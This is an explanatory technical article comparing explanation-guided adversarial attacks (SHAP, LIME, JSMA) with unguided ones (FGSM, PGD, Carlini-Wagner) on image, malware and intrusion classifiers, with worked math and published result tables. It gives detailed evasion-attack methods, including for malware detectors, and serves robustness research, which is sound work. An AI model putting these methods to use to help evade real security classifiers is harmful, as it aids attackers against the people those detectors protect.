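# Comparing explanation-guided and unguided adversarial attacks at fixed perturbation budgets

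## Attacks, explanations and budgets

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning classifier slightly changes an input, such as a photograph, a program file, a record of network traffic or a sentence, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers run such attacks mainly to test how robust a model is. Some attacks use an explanation of the model's decision to choose what to change. The explanation is usually an attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. People who propose explanation-guided attacks usually report that these attacks beat unguided ones. Whether they do depends on what the experimenters held equal: how much each attacker could change, what each knew about the model, and how well each method was tuned.

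### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier f receives an input x, which has d features (such as the pixels of an image) and a correct label y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ and submits x′ = x + δ. If f classifies x correctly but misclassifies x′, and δ is small, x′ is an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls such perturbations "small but intentionally worst-case", which distinguishes them from ordinary noise. An untargeted attack succeeds if f outputs any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if f outputs a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

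"Small" needs a number. A perturbation budget is the largest perturbation that the rules allow, and it consists of a distance metric and a bound, ε. Three metrics are in common use. L0 counts the features that changed. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared δᵢ. L∞ is the largest change to any one feature. For the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) they come out as follows:

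- L0 = 2, because two entries differ from zero
- L2 = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5
- L∞ = 0.4

Two attackers have the same budget only under a stated metric, because metrics can rank the same perturbations differently. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an L0 of 4, an L2 of 0.2 and an L∞ of 0.1, so it is larger than the previous example by L0 but smaller by L2 and L∞. These differences can grow with the number of features. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 7 and an L∞ of 0.25, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three.

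Some domains add conditions that no distance measure captures. For example, Amich and Eshete (2021) note in *EG-Booster* that malware must still behave as malware after the attacker alters it.

The usual measure of success is the evasion rate, the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the model misclassifies afterwards. An evasion rate means little without its budget, because at ε = 0 it is zero for every attack, and with a large enough ε the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. An evasion curve plots the evasion rate against the budget and is much harder to misread than a single point. The budget is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can query and can change, and what counts as success. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) divides the threat model into a goal, a strategy space and knowledge.

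### FGSM, PGD and attacks without a fixed budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's own attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), spends an L∞ budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J is the loss, which training reduces and the attacker tries to increase. Its gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per feature, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each feature by ε in that direction.

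For a linear model nothing better is possible. If the model's score is w·x, a perturbation η shifts it by w·η, and when no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, the largest shift comes from ηᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). With n features and weights of average size m the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of features while the L∞ size stays at ε. Random signs would spend exactly the same budget and shift the score by zero on average. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST they drove a simple softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%. (An error rate also counts any digits that a model got wrong to begin with, so it is not quite an evasion rate.)

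Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step. Π then moves the result back inside the budget, which for L∞ means clipping each feature's change to ±ε. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) defines Π so that it also enforces the domain's constraints on valid inputs. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and runs the procedure several times.

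Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from two small image datasets under L∞, and they acknowledged that there might be rare points with much higher loss that gradient methods do not find. Even so, an explanation computed from the same gradients probably adds little to a well-run PGD attack under L∞. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

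A win over FGSM is worth much less. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that its design aims at speed and not at the smallest perturbation. Their own attack drops the fixed bound altogether. It is a minimum-norm attack, one that looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and it minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen metric, g is a function that falls below zero exactly when the attack succeeds, and the constant c sets how much success counts against size. x + δ must remain a valid image.

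FGSM and PGD return success or failure at a given ε, while a minimum-norm attack returns the size of the perturbation it needed. A minimum-norm attack may well succeed on nearly every input by using larger perturbations on the hard ones, so its raw evasion rate is not comparable with that of PGD at ε = 0.1. But its perturbation sizes are easy to convert into evasion rates at fixed budgets. If it needs perturbations of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30 on three inputs, its evasion rate is one third at a budget of 0.1, two thirds at 0.2 and 100% at 0.3. These rates can be plotted as an evasion curve and compared with the curve for PGD. Using a fixed-budget attack to find the minimum perturbation is less reliable. An attacker can lower ε until FGSM only just succeeds, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that the result may still not be minimal, because the search covers only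 the line along the sign vector.

### Four ways to compute an attribution

An attribution method takes a model and an input and returns one number per feature. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for the class being explained.

The plain gradient, or saliency map, is the simplest:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, often as an absolute value

The gradient takes one backward pass through the network to compute, but it describes the model only at the input x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there onwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

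Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input b (a black image, for example) to x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with b = 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0) because integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. They therefore measure a feature's contribution to the score rather than the score's sensitivity to a small change. Sundararajan and colleagues report that computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

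LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. It removes random subsets of features from the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, restate its objective, which in the usual squared-error form is

minimise over g: Σ π(z) · [f(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

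Here z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features stay, x_z is the input with the others removed, π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of g are the attributions. For images, each feature is normally a patch of pixels, so an attacker who wants to change single pixels gets a fairly coarse map. LIME "removes" a patch by replacing it with an average of its neighbours.

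SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing out a joint payoff among players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. If the features arrive in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. A SHAP value is the average change in expected output when feature i arrives. Exact computation takes 2ᵈ evaluations, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Kernel SHAP approximates the values by sampling subsets and fitting LIME's linear model with a particular choice of weights and no complexity penalty. Faster variants, such as Deep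 SHAP for neural networks and TreeSHAP for decision trees, use the structure of a particular type of model.

The methods an attacker can use depend on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights and can compute everything above. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, which may include scores or only a label. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only queries, while plain gradients, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP and TreeSHAP need white-box access.

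| Method | Access it needs | Main cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | White-box | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| LIME | Queries | At least one query per sampled subset |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries | At least one query per sampled subset |
| Deep SHAP, TreeSHAP | White-box | Depends on the model's structure |

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Even a single method can give different answers under different settings. For the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), integrated gradients assign ½ to each feature with the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 with the baseline (1, 0). Both answers are valid, but an attacker would change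 different features depending on which one they followed. A result obtained with SHAP under particular settings may therefore not hold for other settings or other explanation methods.

### What an attacker does with an explanation

An explanation-guided attack uses an attribution of the model's decision to choose, order or scale its changes. It differs from an attack that falsifies explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used the latter kind to make racially biased classifiers look innocuous to both methods. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, used another to alter an image's explanation while keeping the predicted class the same.

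An attacker can use the scores in three ways. Suppose an input has four features whose attributions towards the correct label are 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.

If the budget allows two changes, the attacker can use the scores to choose the features at 0.4 and 0.1, since those two support the correct prediction.

The attacker can also use the scores to set the direction or size of each change. If a feature has a positive score measured against a baseline, the attacker might move it towards that baseline to try to remove its support. The attacker may change a feature with a score of 0.4 four times as much as one with a score of 0.1, or use only the signs of the scores.

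Finally, the attacker can prune a finished perturbation. Suppose FGSM has moved all four features by ε. The feature with weight −0.3 already counted against the correct label before the attack, so changing it may have been unnecessary. The attacker restores its original value and checks whether the model still misclassifies the input. If it does, L0 has dropped from 4 to 3 and L2 has shrunk a little, while L∞ is still ε. Amich and Eshete use explanations both to choose features and to prune, perturbing features with positive weights and undoing changes to features with negative weights. Pruning does not require an explanation, though. An attacker can also restore features in random order and query the model after each one. This takes more queries, and a guided pruner should do better.

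By convention, "unguided" covers any attack that uses no attribution, even if it uses gradients or queries, so FGSM and PGD count as unguided. But a gradient is itself an explanation. The usual cross-entropy loss is J = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its gradient is −∇p / p, and since p is positive, every entry has the opposite sign to the same entry in ∇p, which is the saliency map for the correct class. FGSM therefore moves every feature by ε against the sign of a saliency map. An experiment that tests a SHAP-guided attack against PGD compares two guides, and if SHAP wins, either SHAP was the better guide in that set-up or PGD was run badly.

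Testing whether an explanation contributes to an attack's success requires replacing the explanation's feature ranking with a control ranking that is random, reversed or taken from the gradient, while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Comparison with a different attack cannot isolate the explanation's effect, because the two attacks also differ in step size, stopping rule and many other respects.

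### Where the explanation comes from

An attacker can obtain an explanation in four ways. Each requires comparison with a different unguided attack, because a fair comparison gives both attacks the same access and differs only in whether the explanation is used.

An attacker with full access computes the explanation from the model's weights. The same weights would allow PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack, so a fair comparison uses the strongest unguided white-box attack for the chosen metric, with a tuned step size and several restarts. Both attacks should also get the same amount of computation, so if integrated gradients took 100 gradient calls, the unguided attack should get 100 more steps.

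Some services return an explanation along with the prediction. For example, a diagnostic tool might show a clinician which parts of a scan mattered. Pesce and colleagues assume an attacker who sees predictions and explanations but not the model's weights. The fair baseline is a black-box attack that makes the same number of queries but doesn't use the explanations. The difference in evasion rate between the two attacks measures how much the explanations help the attacker. If the service returns signed gradients, it reveals nearly everything FGSM needs, so the comparison should include a second baseline that uses the returned map directly in FGSM. Otherwise, the effect of the leaked gradient would be mistaken for a benefit of the more elaborate guided attack.

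If the service returns only predictions, the attacker can estimate an explanation with LIME or Kernel SHAP, which requires queries. If the attacker uses 1,000 queries for the explanation and 50 for the attack, a query-only attack should also be allowed 1,050. Leaving out the explanation queries makes almost any guided attack look query-efficient.

Lastly, the attacker can train a substitute model on similar data or on the target's outputs. The attacker then computes explanations of the substitute, hoping that the target relies on the same features. The natural unguided baseline is a transfer attack, which runs PGD on the same substitute and submits the results to the target. A black-box baseline without a substitute would be too weak, because the guided attacker has a whole model that the baseline lacks.

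Some published attacks combine methods that need different levels of access to the model. Amich and Eshete use explanation methods that need only queries, but they combine them with attacks including FGSM and PGD, which need the model's weights. The combined attack therefore requires white-box access and should be compared with an unguided white-box attack.

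## What an explanation can add under each distance metric

How much an attacker can gain from an explanation depends on the distance metric. This is easiest to see in a linear model, where the best attack under each metric has an exact formula. Suppose the model classifies an input x correctly only when its score f(x) = w·x + b is at least 0. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of all wᵢδᵢ, so the attacker wants this sum to be as negative as the budget allows.

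### The largest drop under L∞, L2 and L0

Suppose for now that features can take any value. Under L∞ the best attack is the sign step that FGSM takes, since changing one feature uses up none of the budget for the others. Each feature lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|:

largest drop under L∞ = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Under L2 the features compete, because a larger change to one leaves less for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that w·δ can't be lower than −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points exactly opposite to w. The best perturbation is therefore δ = −εw/‖w‖₂, which changes each feature in proportion to its weight:

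largest drop under L2 = ε‖w‖₂

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves the general rule that the drop is ε times the dual norm of w. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that a similar rule holds for neural networks. When ε is small, the largest possible increase in the loss is approximately ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient, so the network behaves like a linear model whose weights are the loss gradient.

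*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) makes the common argument that SHAP has an advantage over gradient-sign attacks because the latter ignore how much each pixel matters. By the formulas above, this is not a weakness under L∞, because every pixel may move by ε, and moving one by less because it matters less leaves part of the budget unused. Under L2, magnitudes do matter, but the optimal step uses the magnitudes of the gradient, not of the SHAP values.

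L0 needs limits on the features, since otherwise the attacker could change a single feature by a huge amount and lower the score as far as they liked. If feature i must stay between lᵢ and uᵢ, the largest drop it can produce alone is

Dᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ) if wᵢ is positive, or |wᵢ|(uᵢ − xᵢ) if wᵢ is negative

In a linear model, these drops add up, so with a budget of k features, the best attack changes the k features with the largest Dᵢ.

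Suppose the attacker changes only a set S of features that an explanation picked out. Under L2 or L∞, every perturbation available to this attacker is also available to an unrestricted attacker with the same budget. So for any model, linear or not, the best restricted attack can match the best unrestricted one but never beat it. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) makes the corresponding point about minimum-norm attacks, that a restricted attack reaches the smallest possible perturbation once S contains every feature that the unrestricted optimum changes.

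Restricting an attack to a subset of features can weaken it a lot. In a linear model with equal weights, an attacker who perturbs only 10% of the features can achieve 10% of the largest possible drop in the model's score under L∞ and about 32% (√0.1) under L2.

A restricted attack can still beat a suboptimal one. Take w = (4, 3, 1, 0.5), ignore feature limits, and give a sign attack like FGSM an L2 budget of ε. It moves each of the four features by ε/2 and lowers the score by 4.25ε. An attacker who moves only the first two features, in proportion to their weights, lowers it by 5ε. Someone could truthfully report that selecting features beat FGSM at the same L2 budget, even though a plain gradient step on all four features lowers the score by 5.12ε, more than either attack.

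Under L0, unlike the other metrics, even the unrestricted attacker has to leave features out. Most of the problem is choosing which features to change, and a ranking of features is a candidate solution. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 10 pixels out of 784. In a linear model the attacker can find the best set by sorting the Dᵢ, but *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) calls finding the optimal set intractable for neural networks. A guided attack still can't beat the optimal L0 attack, but nobody has that optimal attack for a large network, so guidance has the most to offer under L0.

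How much an explanation helps depends on how uneven the drops are. If all the Dᵢ were equal, any k features would work equally well, so ranking them would not help. Some defences rely on this. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) tested one detector whose training caps the size of every weight, so that a few features cannot dominate. For one malicious app, an attacker had to add 39 features to evade this detector, compared with 31 for a detector that relied on its features less evenly.

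### Contribution and sensitivity

For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP formula becomes very simple. When feature i joins the set of known features, the expected score changes by wᵢxᵢ − wᵢ · meanᵢ, whichever other features are already known. Averaging the same number over all orders of arrival changes nothing, so, as Lundberg and Lee state,

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ)

A feature's contribution is how much of the current score it accounts for, compared with an average input. Its weight wᵢ is a sensitivity, or how fast the score changes as the feature changes. A feature at its mean contributes zero, however large its weight is.

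For a feature with a positive weight, the SHAP value differs from Dᵢ only in using the feature's mean where Dᵢ uses its lowest allowed value. SHAP gives the drop from moving the feature to its average, whereas the attacker needs the drop from moving it as far as it will go. If the reference value were the attacker's best value for every feature, SHAP would rank the features perfectly, but it would then be the same as Dᵢ and take more computation.

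Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the distinction with two investments whose value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000. Yet an extra dollar does almost ten times as much good in the second. The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct answers to different questions. Ancona and colleagues name adversarial perturbation as an application of sensitivity, which they call "local" attribution. (*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) draws the same line but calls contribution "saliency", which is confusing, given that "saliency map" usually means the plain gradient.)

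*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that no attribution method that gives one score per feature can satisfy both notions, because even a linear model with d features has d + 1 parameters.

Contribution scores can be uninformative for an attack. In Melis and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could add components to an app but not remove any, because removal might break the malware. One of their explanation methods multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which is 0 for an absent component and 1 for a present one, so every feature the attacker can change scores zero. In their linear detectors, the best components to add are those with the most negative weights.

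Another problem arises when a model ignores feature 2 but uses feature 1, and the two are correlated. Learning x₂ then changes the expected value of x₁, and with it the expected score. The version of SHAP that conditions on known features, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) works out for linear models, can therefore give feature 2 a nonzero value, even though changing feature 2 would not change the score. The "interventional" version avoids this. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), it gives wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ) whether or not the features are independent.

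### A worked example

This example uses the earlier weights, w = (4, 3, 1, 0.5), with b = −1.6 and every feature between 0 and 1. The input is x = (0.5, 1, 1, 0.2), so f = 2 + 3 + 1 + 0.1 − 1.6 = 4.5. All the weights are positive, so the attacker lowers features towards 0.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Mean | SHAP value | Largest drop Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
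| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Under an L0 budget of two features, an attacker who follows SHAP sets features 2 and 3 to zero. The score falls by 4.0, to 0.5, and the attack fails. The best pair is features 1 and 2, which lowers the score by 5.0, to −0.5, and succeeds. The other four pairs lower it by at most 3.1. Choosing a pair at random therefore succeeds one time in six, which is better than following SHAP.

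The plain gradient ranks features 1 and 2 first, and they are the best pair. It won't always find the best pair, because it ignores how far a feature can still move. If feature 1 were already at 0, the gradient would still rank it first, even though changing it would be useless. Multiplying the weight by how far the feature can still move gives Dᵢ, which solves the linear problem exactly without any explanation.

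With an L∞ budget of ε = 0.7, lowering every feature as far as the budget and the limits allow reduces the score by 2 + 2.1 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 4.9, which is enough for the attack to succeed. Changing only the SHAP pair reduces the score by 2.8, and changing the best pair reduces it by 4.1, so both attacks fail. EG-Booster changes only positively attributed features, so it would leave out feature 1, the most sensitive of the four, and fail with a reduction of 2.9.

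L2 lies between the other two metrics. The smallest perturbation that brings the score down to 0 has a length of about 0.93. Changing only the best pair of features takes a length of about 0.97, so restricting the attack to well-chosen features makes the perturbation only slightly longer. An attack on the SHAP pair fails at any L2 budget, because even setting both features to zero doesn't bring the score down to 0.

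The numbers in this example suit the argument, and others where SHAP does well are easy to find. If the means were zero, the SHAP values would equal the last column and would identify the best pair. But the example shows that a SHAP value can't be read as a measure of vulnerability without further argument, which people still do. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) studies a model that sets the output of generators in a power grid. It scores a feature's vulnerability as its SHAP value for that model divided by its SHAP value for an attack detector. For a single input, a feature like feature 1 would score zero.

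Averaging absolute SHAP values over many inputs helps somewhat. In a linear model, the average is |wᵢ| times the feature's typical distance from its mean, so a feature the model is sensitive to no longer scores zero just because its value in one input equals the mean. But a feature that rarely varies in the data still ranks low, even if an attacker could change it a lot.

### Do high attributions mark the features that are easy to attack?

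For neural networks the question is partly empirical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) begins with a theorem that applies to every attribution method with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs, and in a model without interactions between features, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature.

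"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves a limit on methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the model class is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any attribution value and any behaviour near an input x, some model has both. A feature with an attribution of 2 might raise the output, lower it or do nothing when it increases slightly, so someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a random guess. This is because these methods also depend on what the model does at reference inputs far from x, and a network can behave differently there than it does near x. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem for sufficiently small changes, and the theorem doesn't apply to linear models.

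The theorem concerns the worst case over all models, so attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked how well each method predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. An attacker needs the first prediction to choose a direction and the second to choose a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both. The gradient and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

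Hsieh and colleagues ran nearly the experiment an L0 attacker would want. They used an explanation to rank the features of an input, allowed PGD to change only the top K, and recorded the smallest L2 perturbation that caused a misclassification. They repeated this for different values of K and computed the area under the curve of perturbation size against K, averaged over 100 random inputs. A smaller area means that the top-ranked features are easier to attack. The datasets were MNIST, ImageNet (photographs) and Yahoo! Answers (text).

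| Feature ranking | MNIST | ImageNet | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 45.53 | 2.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 46.28 | 3.14 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 60.02 | 3.34 |
| Random order | 193.75 | 56.11 | 7.64 |
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 43.97 | 2.41 |

SHAP was far better than a random order on MNIST and on text, but slightly worse on ImageNet. The plain gradient beat SHAP on all three datasets, and also beat integrated gradients, though by very little on the images. So a SHAP-guided attack may well beat one guided by a random ranking and still do worse than one guided by the gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute.

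These results look better for explanations than Bilodeau and colleagues' do, but the tasks differ. Judging the effect of one pixel is harder than finding a large group of pixels that matter together. Much of an MNIST image is empty border, so a map that only located the digit would probably beat a random order. SHAP's ImageNet result may partly reflect poor estimation, since Hsieh and colleagues note that its maps there looked rather noisy. PGD also gives only upper bounds on the smallest perturbation.

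Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that the gradient does well because it needs no reference value. They used zero as the reference for the other methods, so integrated gradients assigns black pixels a contribution of zero. But turning some black pixels white can make a 7 look like a 9, and an attacker would want to know which pixels to change.

### What changes in nonlinear models

The last row of the table shows that the gradient ranking can be improved on. Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues' own method, builds its set of features by measuring how much each addition helps the attack. It was about 10% better than the gradient on MNIST, 3% on ImageNet and 17% on text, though it had the advantage of optimising the same quantity that the table reports.

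Much of this room probably comes from interactions between features. Consider the score f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2x₃ − 0.5 at x = (1, 0.9, 1), where f = 0.7, with features between 0 and 1 and a budget of two changes. The gradient is (1, 0, 0.2), which ranks features 1 and 3 highest. Setting those to zero only lowers f to 0.4, because feature 2 keeps the maximum at 0.9. Setting each feature to zero separately lowers f by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so this test selects the same two features. SHAP values with zero as the reference are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.2, which rank features 1 and 2 highest, and setting those to zero lowers f to −0.3. SHAP finds this stronger attack because it averages over what happens when other features are absent.

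Redundancy of this kind is common in images. Mollard and colleagues observe that neutralising the pixels that support a class may not change the prediction, because neighbouring pixels carry the same information. Like SHAP, Greedy-AS averages over sets of features, but it averages each feature's effect on the smallest successful perturbation rather than on the model's output.

No single list of scores can account for all interactions between features, though. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five attribution methods they study predict the effect of removing any set of features only if the model behaves linearly. On an MNIST digit, they compared integrated gradients with a method that blanks out one pixel at a time. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the one-pixel method lowered the model's score faster at first, but integrated gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. The better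 explanation for guiding an attack can therefore depend on the L0 budget.

Attributions can also become outdated as the attack changes the input. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so one ranking stays valid for the whole attack. In a network, changing one feature can alter the importance of the others. In the last example, an attacker who recomputed the gradient after setting feature 1 to zero would get (0, 1, 0.2), change feature 2 next and succeed, using two gradient computations in total. PGD recomputes its gradient at every step, so an attack that ranks the features only once competes against it with outdated information.

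*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) reports that the SHAP ranks of some network-traffic features change greatly when the traffic is under attack. For a classifier of phishing websites, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) reports that the features with the largest gradients overlap with those whose SHAP values drift most, although it names different features as examples of each. Both findings are weaker evidence than they seem that a feature ranking goes out of date during an attack, because SHAP values change as the input moves even in a linear model, where the sensitivities stay fixed. A better test would check whether an attack guided by a recomputed ranking succeeds more easily than one guided by the old ranking.

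Finally, the proof that a restricted attack can't beat an unrestricted one under L2 or L∞ compares the best attack of each kind, and a real attack may fall well short of the best. FGSM takes a single step, and even PGD can fail if the network's gradients are close to zero or misleading. An attacker with only a few hundred queries may do better by searching fewer dimensions than by spreading the queries over every pixel. In these cases an explanation can improve an attack under any metric, by making up for a weakness in the search. Only an experiment can show whether it helps more than extra steps, more restarts or a gradient ranking would.

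## Saliency maps for changing as few pixels as possible

An L0 budget forces every attacker to leave most features unchanged, so a feature ranking can help more than it can under L2 or L∞. The best-known early attack built on such a ranking is the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested on MNIST digits in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA is a targeted white-box attack in which the attacker chooses a wrong class, t.

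### How JSMA picks its pixels

JSMA starts from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel, or 10 rows and 784 columns for MNIST. The entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score of class j changes as pixel i gets brighter. Papernot and colleagues use the scores from before the softmax, the last step that turns them into probabilities, because the softmax produces extreme derivatives.

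Brightening a pixel is useful if it raises the target's score and lowers the total of the other nine. Very few single pixels do both, so JSMA scores pairs. For pixels p and q it computes

α = ∂Fₜ/∂xₚ + ∂Fₜ/∂x_q

β = the same sum, taken over all classes other than t

and gives the pair a score of −αβ if α is positive and β is negative. It rejects all other pairs. Suppose p has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, while q has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel passes alone, since p raises the other classes slightly and q lowers the target. Together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6.

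The attack then runs in a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available (306,936 pairs in the first round) and take the highest.
3. Set both pixels to 1, which is fully white, and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network outputs t, if the pixel budget has run out or if no pixels are left. Otherwise go back to step 1.

JSMA counts as an explanation-guided attack because its scores are plain gradients, extended from one class to all ten. It recomputes the scores after changing each pair of pixels, so the ranking stays current, but it never restores a pixel it has changed.

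Papernot and colleagues set the budget at 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 112 pixels to be changed over 56 rounds. They tried to get each of 30,000 digits misclassified as each of the nine other classes. JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. In an online study, people still read about 90% of the altered digits correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, compared with 95.3% for untouched digits. Above that level, they read 71% correctly.

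A variant that darkens pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues attributed this to the information lost by darkening pixels, though a simpler reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, leaving few pixels to darken.

They ran no other attack and no control ranking on the same digits. The 97% success rate therefore shows that changing a few dozen well-chosen pixels is enough, but not how much of the success came from the saliency map.

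### Optimising first and pruning afterwards

A year later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared JSMA with a new L0 attack. JSMA starts with an empty set of pixels to change and adds to it, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack starts by allowing every pixel to change and then rules out pixels one at a time.

First, it runs their L2 attack on the whole image, which produces a successful perturbation δ. It then estimates how much each pixel contributes to that success:

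rᵢ = −(∂g/∂xᵢ) · δᵢ

where g is the function that falls below zero when the attack succeeds, and the derivative is taken at the attacked image. The attack restores the pixel with the smallest rᵢ to its original value, freezes it, and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution. When the L2 attack can no longer succeed, the last successful set of pixels is the answer. Carlini and Wagner call this set minimal but possibly not minimum, because removing pixels one at a time can also end in the wrong place.

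The attacks used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One version of JSMA used derivatives of the scores before the softmax, and the other used derivatives of the probabilities after it. The table gives the average number of changed pixels for a random target class and for the hardest one.

| Attack | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, random target | CIFAR-10, hardest target |
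|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 16 | 33 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA before softmax | 56 | 180 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA after softmax | 45 | 100 | 110 | 240 |

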